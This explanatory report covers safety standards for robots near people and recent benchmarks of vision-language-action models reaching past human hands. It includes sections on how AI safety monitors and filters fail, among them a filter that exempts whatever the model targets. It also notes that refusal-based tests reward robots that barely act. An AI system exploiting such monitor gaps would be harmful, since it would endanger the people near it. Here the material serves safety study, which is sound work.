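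These changes close blind zones at the edge of the guarded area. The standard also requires further protection against a restart wherever a whole person can fit inside the area, and installers must calculate whether someone there could reach the reset button. Protection against a restart could have saved the 18-year-old who died cleaning a sensor in December 2024.

If the machine itself is moving, the distance must also include how far it travels before it stops. Pilz gives this extra term as:

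*S*<sub>M</sub> = *v*<sub>0</sub>*T* − (*d*/2)*t*<sub>m</sub>² + (*a*/2)*t*<sub>c</sub>²

Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the machine's speed, *d* its deceleration, *t*<sub>m</sub> the braking time, *t*<sub>c</sub> the controller's reaction time and *a* any acceleration during that reaction time. For a mobile robot that drives at a steady 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds, the extra term is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 metres. This increases the distance in the earlier example from 1.65 to 1.95 metres.

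ISO 13855 covers only people aged 14 and over, and it excludes running, jumping and falling. A child running at 3 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in the time the robot in the first example takes to stop. That leaves 15 centimetres between the child and the danger, less than the length of the child's arm. The formula still works if the installer enters a higher speed, but the standard doesn't provide one.

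### How hard a robot may press

Where people and robots have to touch, standards limit the force of contact. According to the gripper maker Robotiq, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, recommends at most 140 newtons for contact with a finger, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. This limit applies when the robot clamps the hand, and it doubles for a brief knock that the hand can recoil from. ISO has since added these limits to its main standard for industrial robots. Robotiq's *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025* describes a test in which one gripper's force stayed below 140 newtons at its full speed and force settings.

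The limits are meant to mark the onset of pain, which comes well before a fracture. Some of the evidence comes from a study for DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, increasing the force until it hurt. At the pad of the index finger, the median pain threshold was 58 newtons. A tenth of the participants felt pain at 35 newtons or less, and nine-tenths felt it at 102 or less. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, results from this project went into ISO/TS 15066.

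The advised 140 newtons is therefore more than most of these people could take on a fingertip without pain. This is partly because a test probe presses on a small area, while a broad or padded surface spreads the load. For this reason the specification also limits pressure, and a robot has to meet both limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls most limits in the specification preliminary, because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, explains that no complete set of verified limits existed when the committee published the specification.

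None of this evidence seems to come from children. A later study of impacts, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, tested 37 adults aged 19 to 32. A child's finger is thinner, so the same grip can produce a higher pressure, and its bones are smaller. If a bone is 70% as long and as wide as an adult's and its material is equally strong, it breaks in bending at about half the force (0.7² = 0.49). This is only a scaling argument, and halving 140 newtons would not produce a proven limit for children. But it means a gripper could have met the adult limit without being shown to be safe for the seven-year-old in Moscow.

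### Failures per hour, and people overlooked

Engineers rate a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a light curtain detects something, by how often it could fail dangerously. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, has five performance levels, from *a* to *e*. Many robot safety functions have to reach level *d*, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At that limit, if a machine ran day and night, its safety function would fail dangerously about once in 114 years, and 1,000 such machines would have about nine of these failures a year.

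A dangerous failure might be a relay that sticks and keeps the stop signal from reaching the motors. Engineers calculate the hourly rate of such failures from the reliability of the parts, the use of duplicate channels and how many faults the self-tests catch. The standard deals with software errors separately, through rules for careful development, so the hourly rate doesn't include cases where the camera works but its software labels a worker as a shelf.

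If a camera system misses 1% of approaches and people approach the robot 100 times a day, it will overlook an average of one approach a day. Level *d* allows less than one dangerous hardware failure in nearly 42,000 days, so the system would overlook people more than 40,000 times as often as its hardware is allowed to fail dangerously.

If people approach the robot 100 times a day, the system could miss no more than one approach in about 4.2 million to overlook someone only once in a million hours. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, a maker would need about 12.5 million test approaches without a miss, which would take one factory more than 340 years at that rate.

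This comparison is harsher than real life, because an overlooked person is not always in the arm's way. A camera also takes several images of each person, though its errors in those images are not independent. A worker in a brown jacket in front of brown cartons looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so the software will probably make the same mistake again. If the errors were independent, a camera that missed a person in 1% of images would miss the same person three times in a row only once in a million. A manufacturer's error rate for single images is therefore a poor guide to how many approaches the camera misses.

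Conventional safety sensors largely avoid this problem because a maker can test them with a simple object. ISO defines a sensor's detection capability as its ability to detect specified test pieces. A rod is a fair substitute for an arm when testing a light curtain, since any opaque object of that thickness will block a beam. ISO 13855 also covers some camera systems, including ones that use stereo vision. These can measure where surfaces are and react to anything in the protected space without classifying it. No single test piece for a classifier can represent people in every posture, kind of clothing and light.

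### Harm without a fault

Car makers have a standard for dangers of this sort, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means preventing harm that occurs even though nothing has malfunctioned. Such harm can occur because the design is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse the system in a way its designers could have foreseen. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and other malfunctions.

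In the Tempe crash, the software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions by design, so a test for broken components would have found nothing wrong.

Under ISO 21448, developers classify situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They address known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive. They look for unknown hazards through simulation, track tests and driving on real roads until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument is never complete because developers can't list situations nobody has thought of, but the hazard in the Tempe crash was already known.

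ISO 21448 covers hazards that road vehicles can create even when nothing has malfunctioned. The same idea applies equally well to robots, including those without classifiers. The forklift in Washington State, for example, probably killed a man while all its sensors were working.

### ISO 10218 and the robots it leaves out

In early 2025 ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, replacing the 2011 editions. Part 1 is for robot makers. Part 2 is for companies that build complete installations, with grippers, conveyors and fences, and now includes the material from ISO/TS 15066. Part 2 treats collaboration as a property of the application, not the robot, because a weak, slow arm is still dangerous if it holds a knife.

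ISO acknowledged in a proposal for further work that the standard does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO's standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in factories. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) also found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still.

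ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that balance actively on legs or wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work. That would mean publication around mid-2028. ISO's catalogue entry for the project, *Robotics*, shows that it had reached the committee draft, an early stage at which committee members review the text. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version.

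The draft covers only industrial environments. A separate ISO working draft, for other mobile industrial robots, is also limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Neither would apply to a humanoid performing in front of children. The closest existing standard is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. ISO has been working on a revision that extends it to service robots in general.

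### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Regulation 2023/1230 will be binding throughout the EU from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Industry groups have asked for more time. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint industry paper, concerns the rules on connected machines. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that industry also wanted at least 24 more months for the AI provisions. An amendment in July did not change the start date, which still stands as of December 2026. *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, an autumn notice from the Swedish research institute RISE, also gives that date.

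Several of the regulation's requirements address failures that have killed people elsewhere, although it would not have applied to these accidents.

| Requirement | Accident with the same weakness |
|---|---|
| When a machine must run with a safeguard disabled, nobody should be able to set off a dangerous movement by acting on its sensors. If the maker cannot ensure this, other measures must make the work area safe. | Goseong, 2023, where a box in a man's hands probably triggered the robot |
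| Whoever starts the machine must be able to check that nobody is in danger, or the controls must prevent the start. Where neither is possible, a warning must give people time to leave or prevent the start. | Ottogi factory, 2026, where staff restarted a robot with a man inside |
| A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this does not create a hazard. | Washington State, 2015, where removing plastic restarted a forklift |
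| A mobile machine that works autonomously must stay in a protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk. | Washington State again, where the sensors covered the path but not the space under the forks |

The regulation also requires some autonomous machines to record data on their safety software's decisions and keep it for a year. These records could show whether a machine overlooked someone, which investigators can rarely establish now. But makers have to provide them only to authorities checking whether the machine complies with the law. A family like the one in Xiangyang, which asked for the robot's log and did not get it, would gain no right to see them.

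The regulation largely excludes household appliances, so it probably won't cover robot vacuum cleaners. Exhibitors may show a machine that doesn't comply at trade fairs and demonstrations if a sign makes this clear and adequate measures protect the people there.

### Safety functions that learn

The regulation permits machine learning in safety functions, but an independent body must assess any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists this among six categories that require outside assessment. Ordinary devices for detecting people are in a less strict group. Their makers can assess them themselves if they follow a harmonised standard (one the EU has recognised for this purpose), according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from the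 Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the regulation also applies.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The phrase plainly covers a detector that keeps learning after it is sold, but makers train most person detectors once and then leave them unchanged. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that these count too, because they learned their behaviour, even if only before sale. That stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, since a model that no longer changes does not evolve. The difference may matter little for now. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that no harmonised machinery standards for AI are available yet. Without one, the maker of a detector that no longer learns would probably need an outside assessor anyway.

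If a machine keeps learning, its maker must set the limits of its safety functions in the risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard, or act beyond its defined task and movement space.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how these rules fit with the AI Act. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have applied directly to some machinery. Instead, the European Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover areas such as risk management, data, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

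The preamble to the July law says that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation and convenience do not count as safety functions. A camera that guides a gripper to boxes would therefore not normally have a safety function, even though its mistakes could break a wrist. The British government's explanation, published by the Department for the Economy, adds that AI can qualify if its failure or malfunction could endanger people. It is unclear whether a camera that works as designed but mistakes a hand for a box has malfunctioned. In the same explanation, the government says it expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present.

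### Whether a learned detector should protect people

The case for learned detectors is strongest where older safeguards work badly. A household robot can't do its job behind a fence, and a driverless forklift needs to ignore loose plastic and pallets but not a kneeling man. A learned detector could recognise a person several metres away and slow the machine early. Refusing to use one until it is nearly perfect may leave people unprotected in the machine's blind zone.

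Critics can argue that nobody knows how to show that a learned detector is good enough. Testing one on millions of approaches is impractical, and a software update may make earlier results obsolete. The EU's criteria for compulsory outside assessment include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing risk, both of which apply to learned detection. Industry also wanted to delay the AI provisions until the work on interpreting them was finished, which suggests that makers were unsure what they would have to prove.

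Much of this disagreement depends on what the detector is allowed to do. If a robot has a laser scanner and its maker adds a learned detector that can only cause extra stops, the scanner still protects anyone the detector misses, as long as nobody has shrunk the scanner's field or grown careless because of the new camera. However, false alarms from the detector cause needless stops. At ten images a second, a false alarm in one image per thousand would halt the robot 36 times an hour unless the software required a detection in several images before stopping.

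The risk is quite different if the detector can cancel the scanner's stop when it labels the obstruction a pallet. This is a form of muting, and anyone the detector labels a pallet loses the scanner's protection. With the earlier figures, that would happen about once a day. It seems reasonable to require only modest evidence for a detector that can only add stops, but evidence close to the hardware standard for one that can cancel them.

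A maker can also let the detector set the robot's speed at a distance and leave the final stop to a scanner. But a home robot has to reach past people and hand them things, which it couldn't do if a scanner stopped it for everything nearby. Limits on force and speed then have to protect people when the detector is wrong, and the force limits are based on pain data from adults.

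## Tests of learned robot policies near human hands and bodies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot movements. Researchers have begun to test these models near human hands, nearly always in simulation. Most tests count collisions, and few show what the model identified the hand as.

### Learning from demonstrations

People usually teach these models by remote control. An operator steers a robot arm through a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, many times over, while the robot records its camera images, the instruction and every command. Training then adjusts the model until its own commands come close to the operator's. *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as imitation learning. In its simplest form, training reduces the average of

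‖*a*<sub>model</sub> − *a*<sub>operator</sub>‖²

where each *a* is a list of numbers that specifies a movement. The formula has no term for people. If no demonstration contains a hand, training gives the model no reason to avoid one.

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *HABIT* that existing robot datasets usually show the robot alone, and that a robot can't learn to pause for a reaching hand from demonstrations that never include one. This gap can carry over into many robot policies because many developers start from the same shared recordings. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026) names Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many institutions and types of robot, as one of the most widely used datasets.

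The training data for these models still includes plenty of hands. Developers often build them on vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that first-person videos of people are now widely used too. The hands in those videos are doing the task, so they show the model how to grasp a cup but not how to keep away from someone else's fingers.

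A VLA model outputs movements rather than object labels, so it may have no separate score for "person" that a designer could use to trigger a stop. In that case, an investigator also couldn't look up how the software had classified the victim, which the NTSB was able to do after the Tempe crash.

*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) reports an experiment where people moved around freely while VLA models controlled two robots. Their movement had "no influence" on performance as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace, and the paper presents this as evidence of reliability around people. The result shows that the robots could still perform the task, but a robot that ignored people completely would have given the same result, since nobody was in the arm's way.

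Even a model that recognises hands perfectly can act too late. VLA models typically produce a batch of commands, which the robot carries out before the model receives a new observation. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model with ten commands to a batch and 20 commands a second, so each batch lasted half a second. A hand can travel a metre in that time at the 2 metres a second that ISO 13855 assumes for a reaching arm.

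### Reaching past a simulated hand

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct test of hand avoidance. A simulated robot arm had to complete a task while a human hand holding an object was in its way. The researchers generated 462 combinations of hand and object using software that models how fingers close around things.

The test had three levels, each with five tasks. The hand stayed still at the first level and moved along a line or circle at the second. The third level used hand postures and handheld objects that were not in the benchmark's training data. Each model tried every task ten times in each of three rounds, so each model completed 150 trials per level.

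Cui and colleagues trained eight VLA models on collision-free demonstrations from the first two levels. A planning program generated the movements in these demonstrations from a few key positions set by a person. During the test, any forbidden contact or excessive gripper force ended the trial as a failure, so a success meant the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Model | Still hand | Moving hand | Unfamiliar hand and object |
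|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| π0 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| π0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| UniVLA | 18.0% | 30.0% | 19.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 44.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 50.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |

π0.5 was the strongest model overall, though OpenVLA-OFT did better with a still hand. Moving hands were no harder than still ones for most models. That may say more about the simulation than about the models, because a hand that travels back and forth along a line is easy to predict.

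π0.5 did much better, at 83% to 89%, in a separate group of tasks that involved interacting with a simulated person. Reaching past a hand seems to be harder for it than working with someone who is part of the task.

### Collisions and other failures

With unfamiliar hands, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of trials and collided in 10.0%, so about 39% failed without a recorded collision. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped too cautiously, swung back and forth until time ran out, or got stuck in a position the arm could not continue from. These failures inconvenience the owner but don't hurt anyone.

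One collision in ten trials is still far too many for a robot that often reaches past people. At 20 reaches a day, it would touch someone about twice a day. However, the test did not measure injury, and any contact, from a light brush to a hard blow, ended the trial.

More training demonstrations reduced collisions a little. In Cui and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar hands, π0.5 had a collision rate of 12.7% when trained on 50 demonstrations per task and 10.0% when trained on 500. That is a difference of about four collisions in 150 trials, which could easily be chance. OpenVLA-OFT's rate fell further, from 20.0% to 11.7%, so the benefit is probably real. Even with 500 demonstrations per task, both models still hit something in at least a tenth of trials.

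A conventional planning program that received the true positions and shapes of everything in the scene succeeded 87% of the time and had no collisions, so most of the tasks were possible without touching the hand. The VLA models had to work out the geometry from camera images, and the comparison is unfair to them in that respect. Still, it suggests that better knowledge of where things are could prevent many of the collisions.

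The kind of demonstration mattered more than the number. After training on scenes without obstacles, π0.5 collided in 60.3% of safety trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 64.0%. This is the best evidence that leaving hands out of the training data is dangerous, though those trials may not all have involved hands. π0.5 also seems to learn more than a fixed detour from training with obstacles, since it took a direct path to its target when Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from a tabletop task.

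Some robots grasped the wrong object steadily and without collisions. A robot told to pick up the bowl next to a box of cookies, for instance, might take a similar object instead. This resembles the popular story of a robot mistaking a person for an object, but here the robots confused one object with another. Because they mainly confused objects that looked alike, and a hand looks quite unlike a bowl, these errors are only weak evidence that a robot would target a hand for grasping. They do show that a smooth grasp doesn't mean the robot has the right target.

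Other benchmarks show the opposite problem, in which a robot finishes its task but does damage on the way. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), 15 models succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their trials were unsafe because of faults that the success rate does not measure, such as excessive contact or disturbing nearby objects.

### Judging contact from pictures

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could in principle watch the robot and warn of a collision. In May 2026, Wang, Xu and Huang tested this in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, using a benchmark called TouchSafeBench. They simulated 2,940 episodes in which a robot shared a home with a walking person, then showed three models short clips made of three moments each.

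One task was to decide whether the robot was safely separated from everything, touching the furniture or walls, or touching the person. The other was to warn of a collision up to about a second before it happened. Each task had 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers.

Wang and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called macro-F1. For a single answer, such as "touching the person", the F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's "touching" answers that are right, with recall, the share of real contacts that it catches:

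F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model detects 75 of 150 contacts with the person and falsely detects contact in 25 other clips. Its recall is 50%, its precision is 75%, and its F1 score is 60%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three answers. A model that always output "safe" would score only about 17%, although a third of its answers would be right.

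GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1, 56%, when it saw the scene from all four cameras. Its F1 score was 73% for contact with the person but 43% for contact with the surroundings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score for early warning, 51%. A human expert who saw the same kinds of clips from all four cameras scored 74% and 75%. Newer models have since appeared and may do better.

Macro-F1 gives a missed collision the same weight as a false alarm, so it is a poor guide to how many people a monitor would protect. Averaged over the models and types of image, the answers were right for 39% of clips in which the robot was touching the person and 57% of those in which it was about to. When the person was close but no collision followed, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm 74% of the time even with all four cameras, compared with 22% for the human expert. Workers would soon learn to ignore such a monitor because its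 alarms would become routine, as they did at the bottling plant in Washington State, where loose plastic set them off.

The errors suggest that the models detected people but misjudged distance and contact. In about half the cases where they failed to warn correctly of a collision with the furniture or walls, they warned of a collision with the person instead. In another kind of error, a wall filled the view of the robot's arm camera, but the model inferred that the robot's body was still clear of the wall. None of these models was controlling the robot, so the results don't show how a VLA model would move the robot in the same scene.

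Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people. Nobody touched the robot in these recordings, so the model had to judge whether anyone had come dangerously close, defined as within a metre. It was right 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would be, and its distance estimates matched the measurements poorly. The test was less realistic because the camera was on a person's head, not on the robot. Still, since these recordings were real, the poor scores can't all be due to artificial images.

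### How a filter changes one movement

A safety filter is separate software that checks each commanded movement and alters or blocks it if it would cause a collision. It can make up for some of what a VLA model hasn't learned, and developers don't have to retrain the model to use it. Cui and colleagues give a simple rule for one. Let *d* be the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle and *d*<sub>safe</sub> the distance it must keep. The margin is *h* = *d* − *d*<sub>safe</sub>, and every movement must satisfy

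*h*<sub>next</sub> ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *h*<sub>now</sub>

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the robot may use up the margin.

In an invented example, suppose a gripper is 20 centimetres from a hand, *d*<sub>safe</sub> is 5 centimetres and *γ* is 0.2. The margin is 15 centimetres and may shrink to no less than 12 in one step, so the gripper may come 3 centimetres closer. If the VLA model commands a 5-centimetre movement towards the hand, the filter cuts it to 3. It allows only 2.4 centimetres in the next step and less in each step after that, so the gripper slows and never enters the last 5 centimetres. The filter leaves sideways movement almost unchanged, which lets the arm go around the hand.

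If the hand moves 4 centimetres towards the gripper during the first step, that movement alone shrinks the margin to 11 centimetres, so the gripper has to back away by 1 centimetre. A filter that doesn't predict the hand's movement will still let the gripper advance 3 centimetres, leaving a gap of 13 centimetres instead of the 17 it had calculated. The filter therefore protects the hand only if it has accurate estimates of the hand's position and movement.

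Three recent filters differ in what they treat as an obstacle and how much of the arm they protect. The results in the next table all come from simulations with π0.5. The test scenes differed, so the collision rates can't be used to rank the filters.

| Filter | What it keeps away from | Part of the arm covered | Collision rate without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | One hazard, named at the start | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 65.62% and 27.27% |
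| Wilkinson and colleagues | All space that the depth cameras show as occupied | Whole arm and anything it holds | 76.9% and 8.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Every tracked object except the one the model is reaching for | Gripper only | About 76% and 27%, with moving obstacles |

Agarwal used objects as hazards, not hands or people. He counted a collision whenever the hazard moved more than a millimetre from where it should have been, even if the robot only pushed something else into it. Counting only direct contact, the rate fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. The robot completed its task about as often with the filter as without it. In a small trial with a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

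The remaining collisions had several causes. In one condition, the collision rate was about 30% when the filter used the hazard's starting position throughout and 22% when it tracked the hazard, so outdated position data accounted for part of the harm. Protecting only the gripper also left blind zones along the arm. In six of 624 trials, a vision-language model misnamed the hazard, and the filter guarded a different object. These were classification errors, but none involved a person.

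If Agarwal's filter can't find a movement that satisfies its rules, it carries out the VLA model's original command. This may be tolerable in an experiment with bottles, but around people the robot would need a safer fallback. The filter also selects a hazard only once, at the start, so it would not treat a hand that reached in later as an obstacle.

The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) treats anything that takes up space as an obstacle, so it can steer the robot around a hand without having to recognise it. Its guarantee holds only if the cameras don't underestimate the size of obstacles. A hand hidden behind a box, for example, might not appear in the filter's map.

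### When the robot reaches for the hand

A filter that kept the gripper away from every object would stop the robot from picking anything up. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solve this by using the VLA model itself to identify the target. The model contains many attention heads, components that give more weight to some parts of an image than others, and they found one that reliably points to the object the robot is about to approach. At every step, their filter removes that object from its list of obstacles and keeps the gripper away from the rest.

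The filter therefore exempts whatever the model is reaching for. Park and colleagues tested it only on objects, but its design implies that it could also exempt a hand. If the VLA model mistakes a hand for the cup it was told to fetch and reaches for it, the model's attention will probably be on the hand. The filter will then stop treating the hand as an obstacle and let the gripper approach. It also won't stop the gripper from closing, because it passes on open and close commands unchanged.

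The filter could still prevent a robot from brushing against a hand while reaching for a cup. But it would fail in the case the headlines describe, when the robot mistakes part of a person for the object it is meant to pick up. The filter does not independently check the target, so the VLA model's output in effect determines what the filter ignores.

The filter exempts nothing when no object clearly has most of the model's attention, and it stops the arm when it finds no safe movement. Neither protection would help if the hand clearly had most of the model's attention. The filter may also fail to track a hand, because Park and colleagues trained its image software to find objects that the robot can handle.

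A developer could add a rule that no part of a person is ever exempt. The robot would then need a separate person detector, and proving that the detector works is difficult. Taking a cup from someone's hand would also become harder, because the gripper has to come within a few centimetres of the fingers.

### Instructions to do harm

Some safety tests concern what people tell the robot to do. In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited images from real robot recordings to add dangers such as a knife near a hand, then gave 13 models either harmful instructions or ordinary ones that would be dangerous to carry out. π0.5 and most of the others failed every time. But only staying almost motionless counted as safe, so a robot that never moved would have passed and one that backed away from the hand would have failed.

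The test measures whether a model refuses, not whether it can recognise or avoid a hand. Further training cut one model's failure rate from 98.92% to 9.67% but also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeStage* of a similar problem with counting only safety violations, because a robot can score well by rarely acting. They therefore report safety and task success together.

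### Tests with real people

Simulations can run thousands of collisions without hurting anyone, but they leave out much of what determines whether a real collision causes harm. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation only approximates friction, soft bodies and contact, and does not capture hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour. Its images also lack some real effects, such as changing light, reflections and motion blur. A simulated hand doesn't flinch or grab at the gripper, but a real person might dodge a slow arm or suddenly reach into its path, so the simulation could overstate or understate the risk of a collision.

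Song and colleagues ran the most informative test with a real person. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on two sets of demonstrations of the same tasks. In one set, the robot worked alone. In the other, a person worked at the same table, and the robot's operator pulled its arms back whenever a collision seemed likely. They then tested the robot beside a person who was sorting waste or packing boxes. The robot needed to give way about two or three times per trial, and the trial failed if there was any contact with the person or something the person was holding.

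Both models did better after training with a person present, and they improved most in these shared-table tasks, where collisions were the main type of failure that came from working with a person. Since the training was otherwise the same, the difference is good evidence that the absence of people from ordinary demonstrations matters, and that adding them teaches a robot to give way.

The test was small, however, with 20 trials per task for each version of each model. Even if a robot got through all 20 without touching the person, its true collision rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The same person took part in every trial, followed a set procedure and knew what to expect, unlike a visitor or a child.

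Wilkinson and colleagues ran their filter on a real arm while people interfered with the scene, so it can work outside a simulation. But nobody seems to have published a test that repeatedly puts a dummy hand in front of an arm controlled by a VLA model, as mower testers do with model feet. The hand could lie beside the target, hold it or wear a glove of the same colour. A force sensor inside it would show whether the gripper stayed below the 140-newton limit for a finger.
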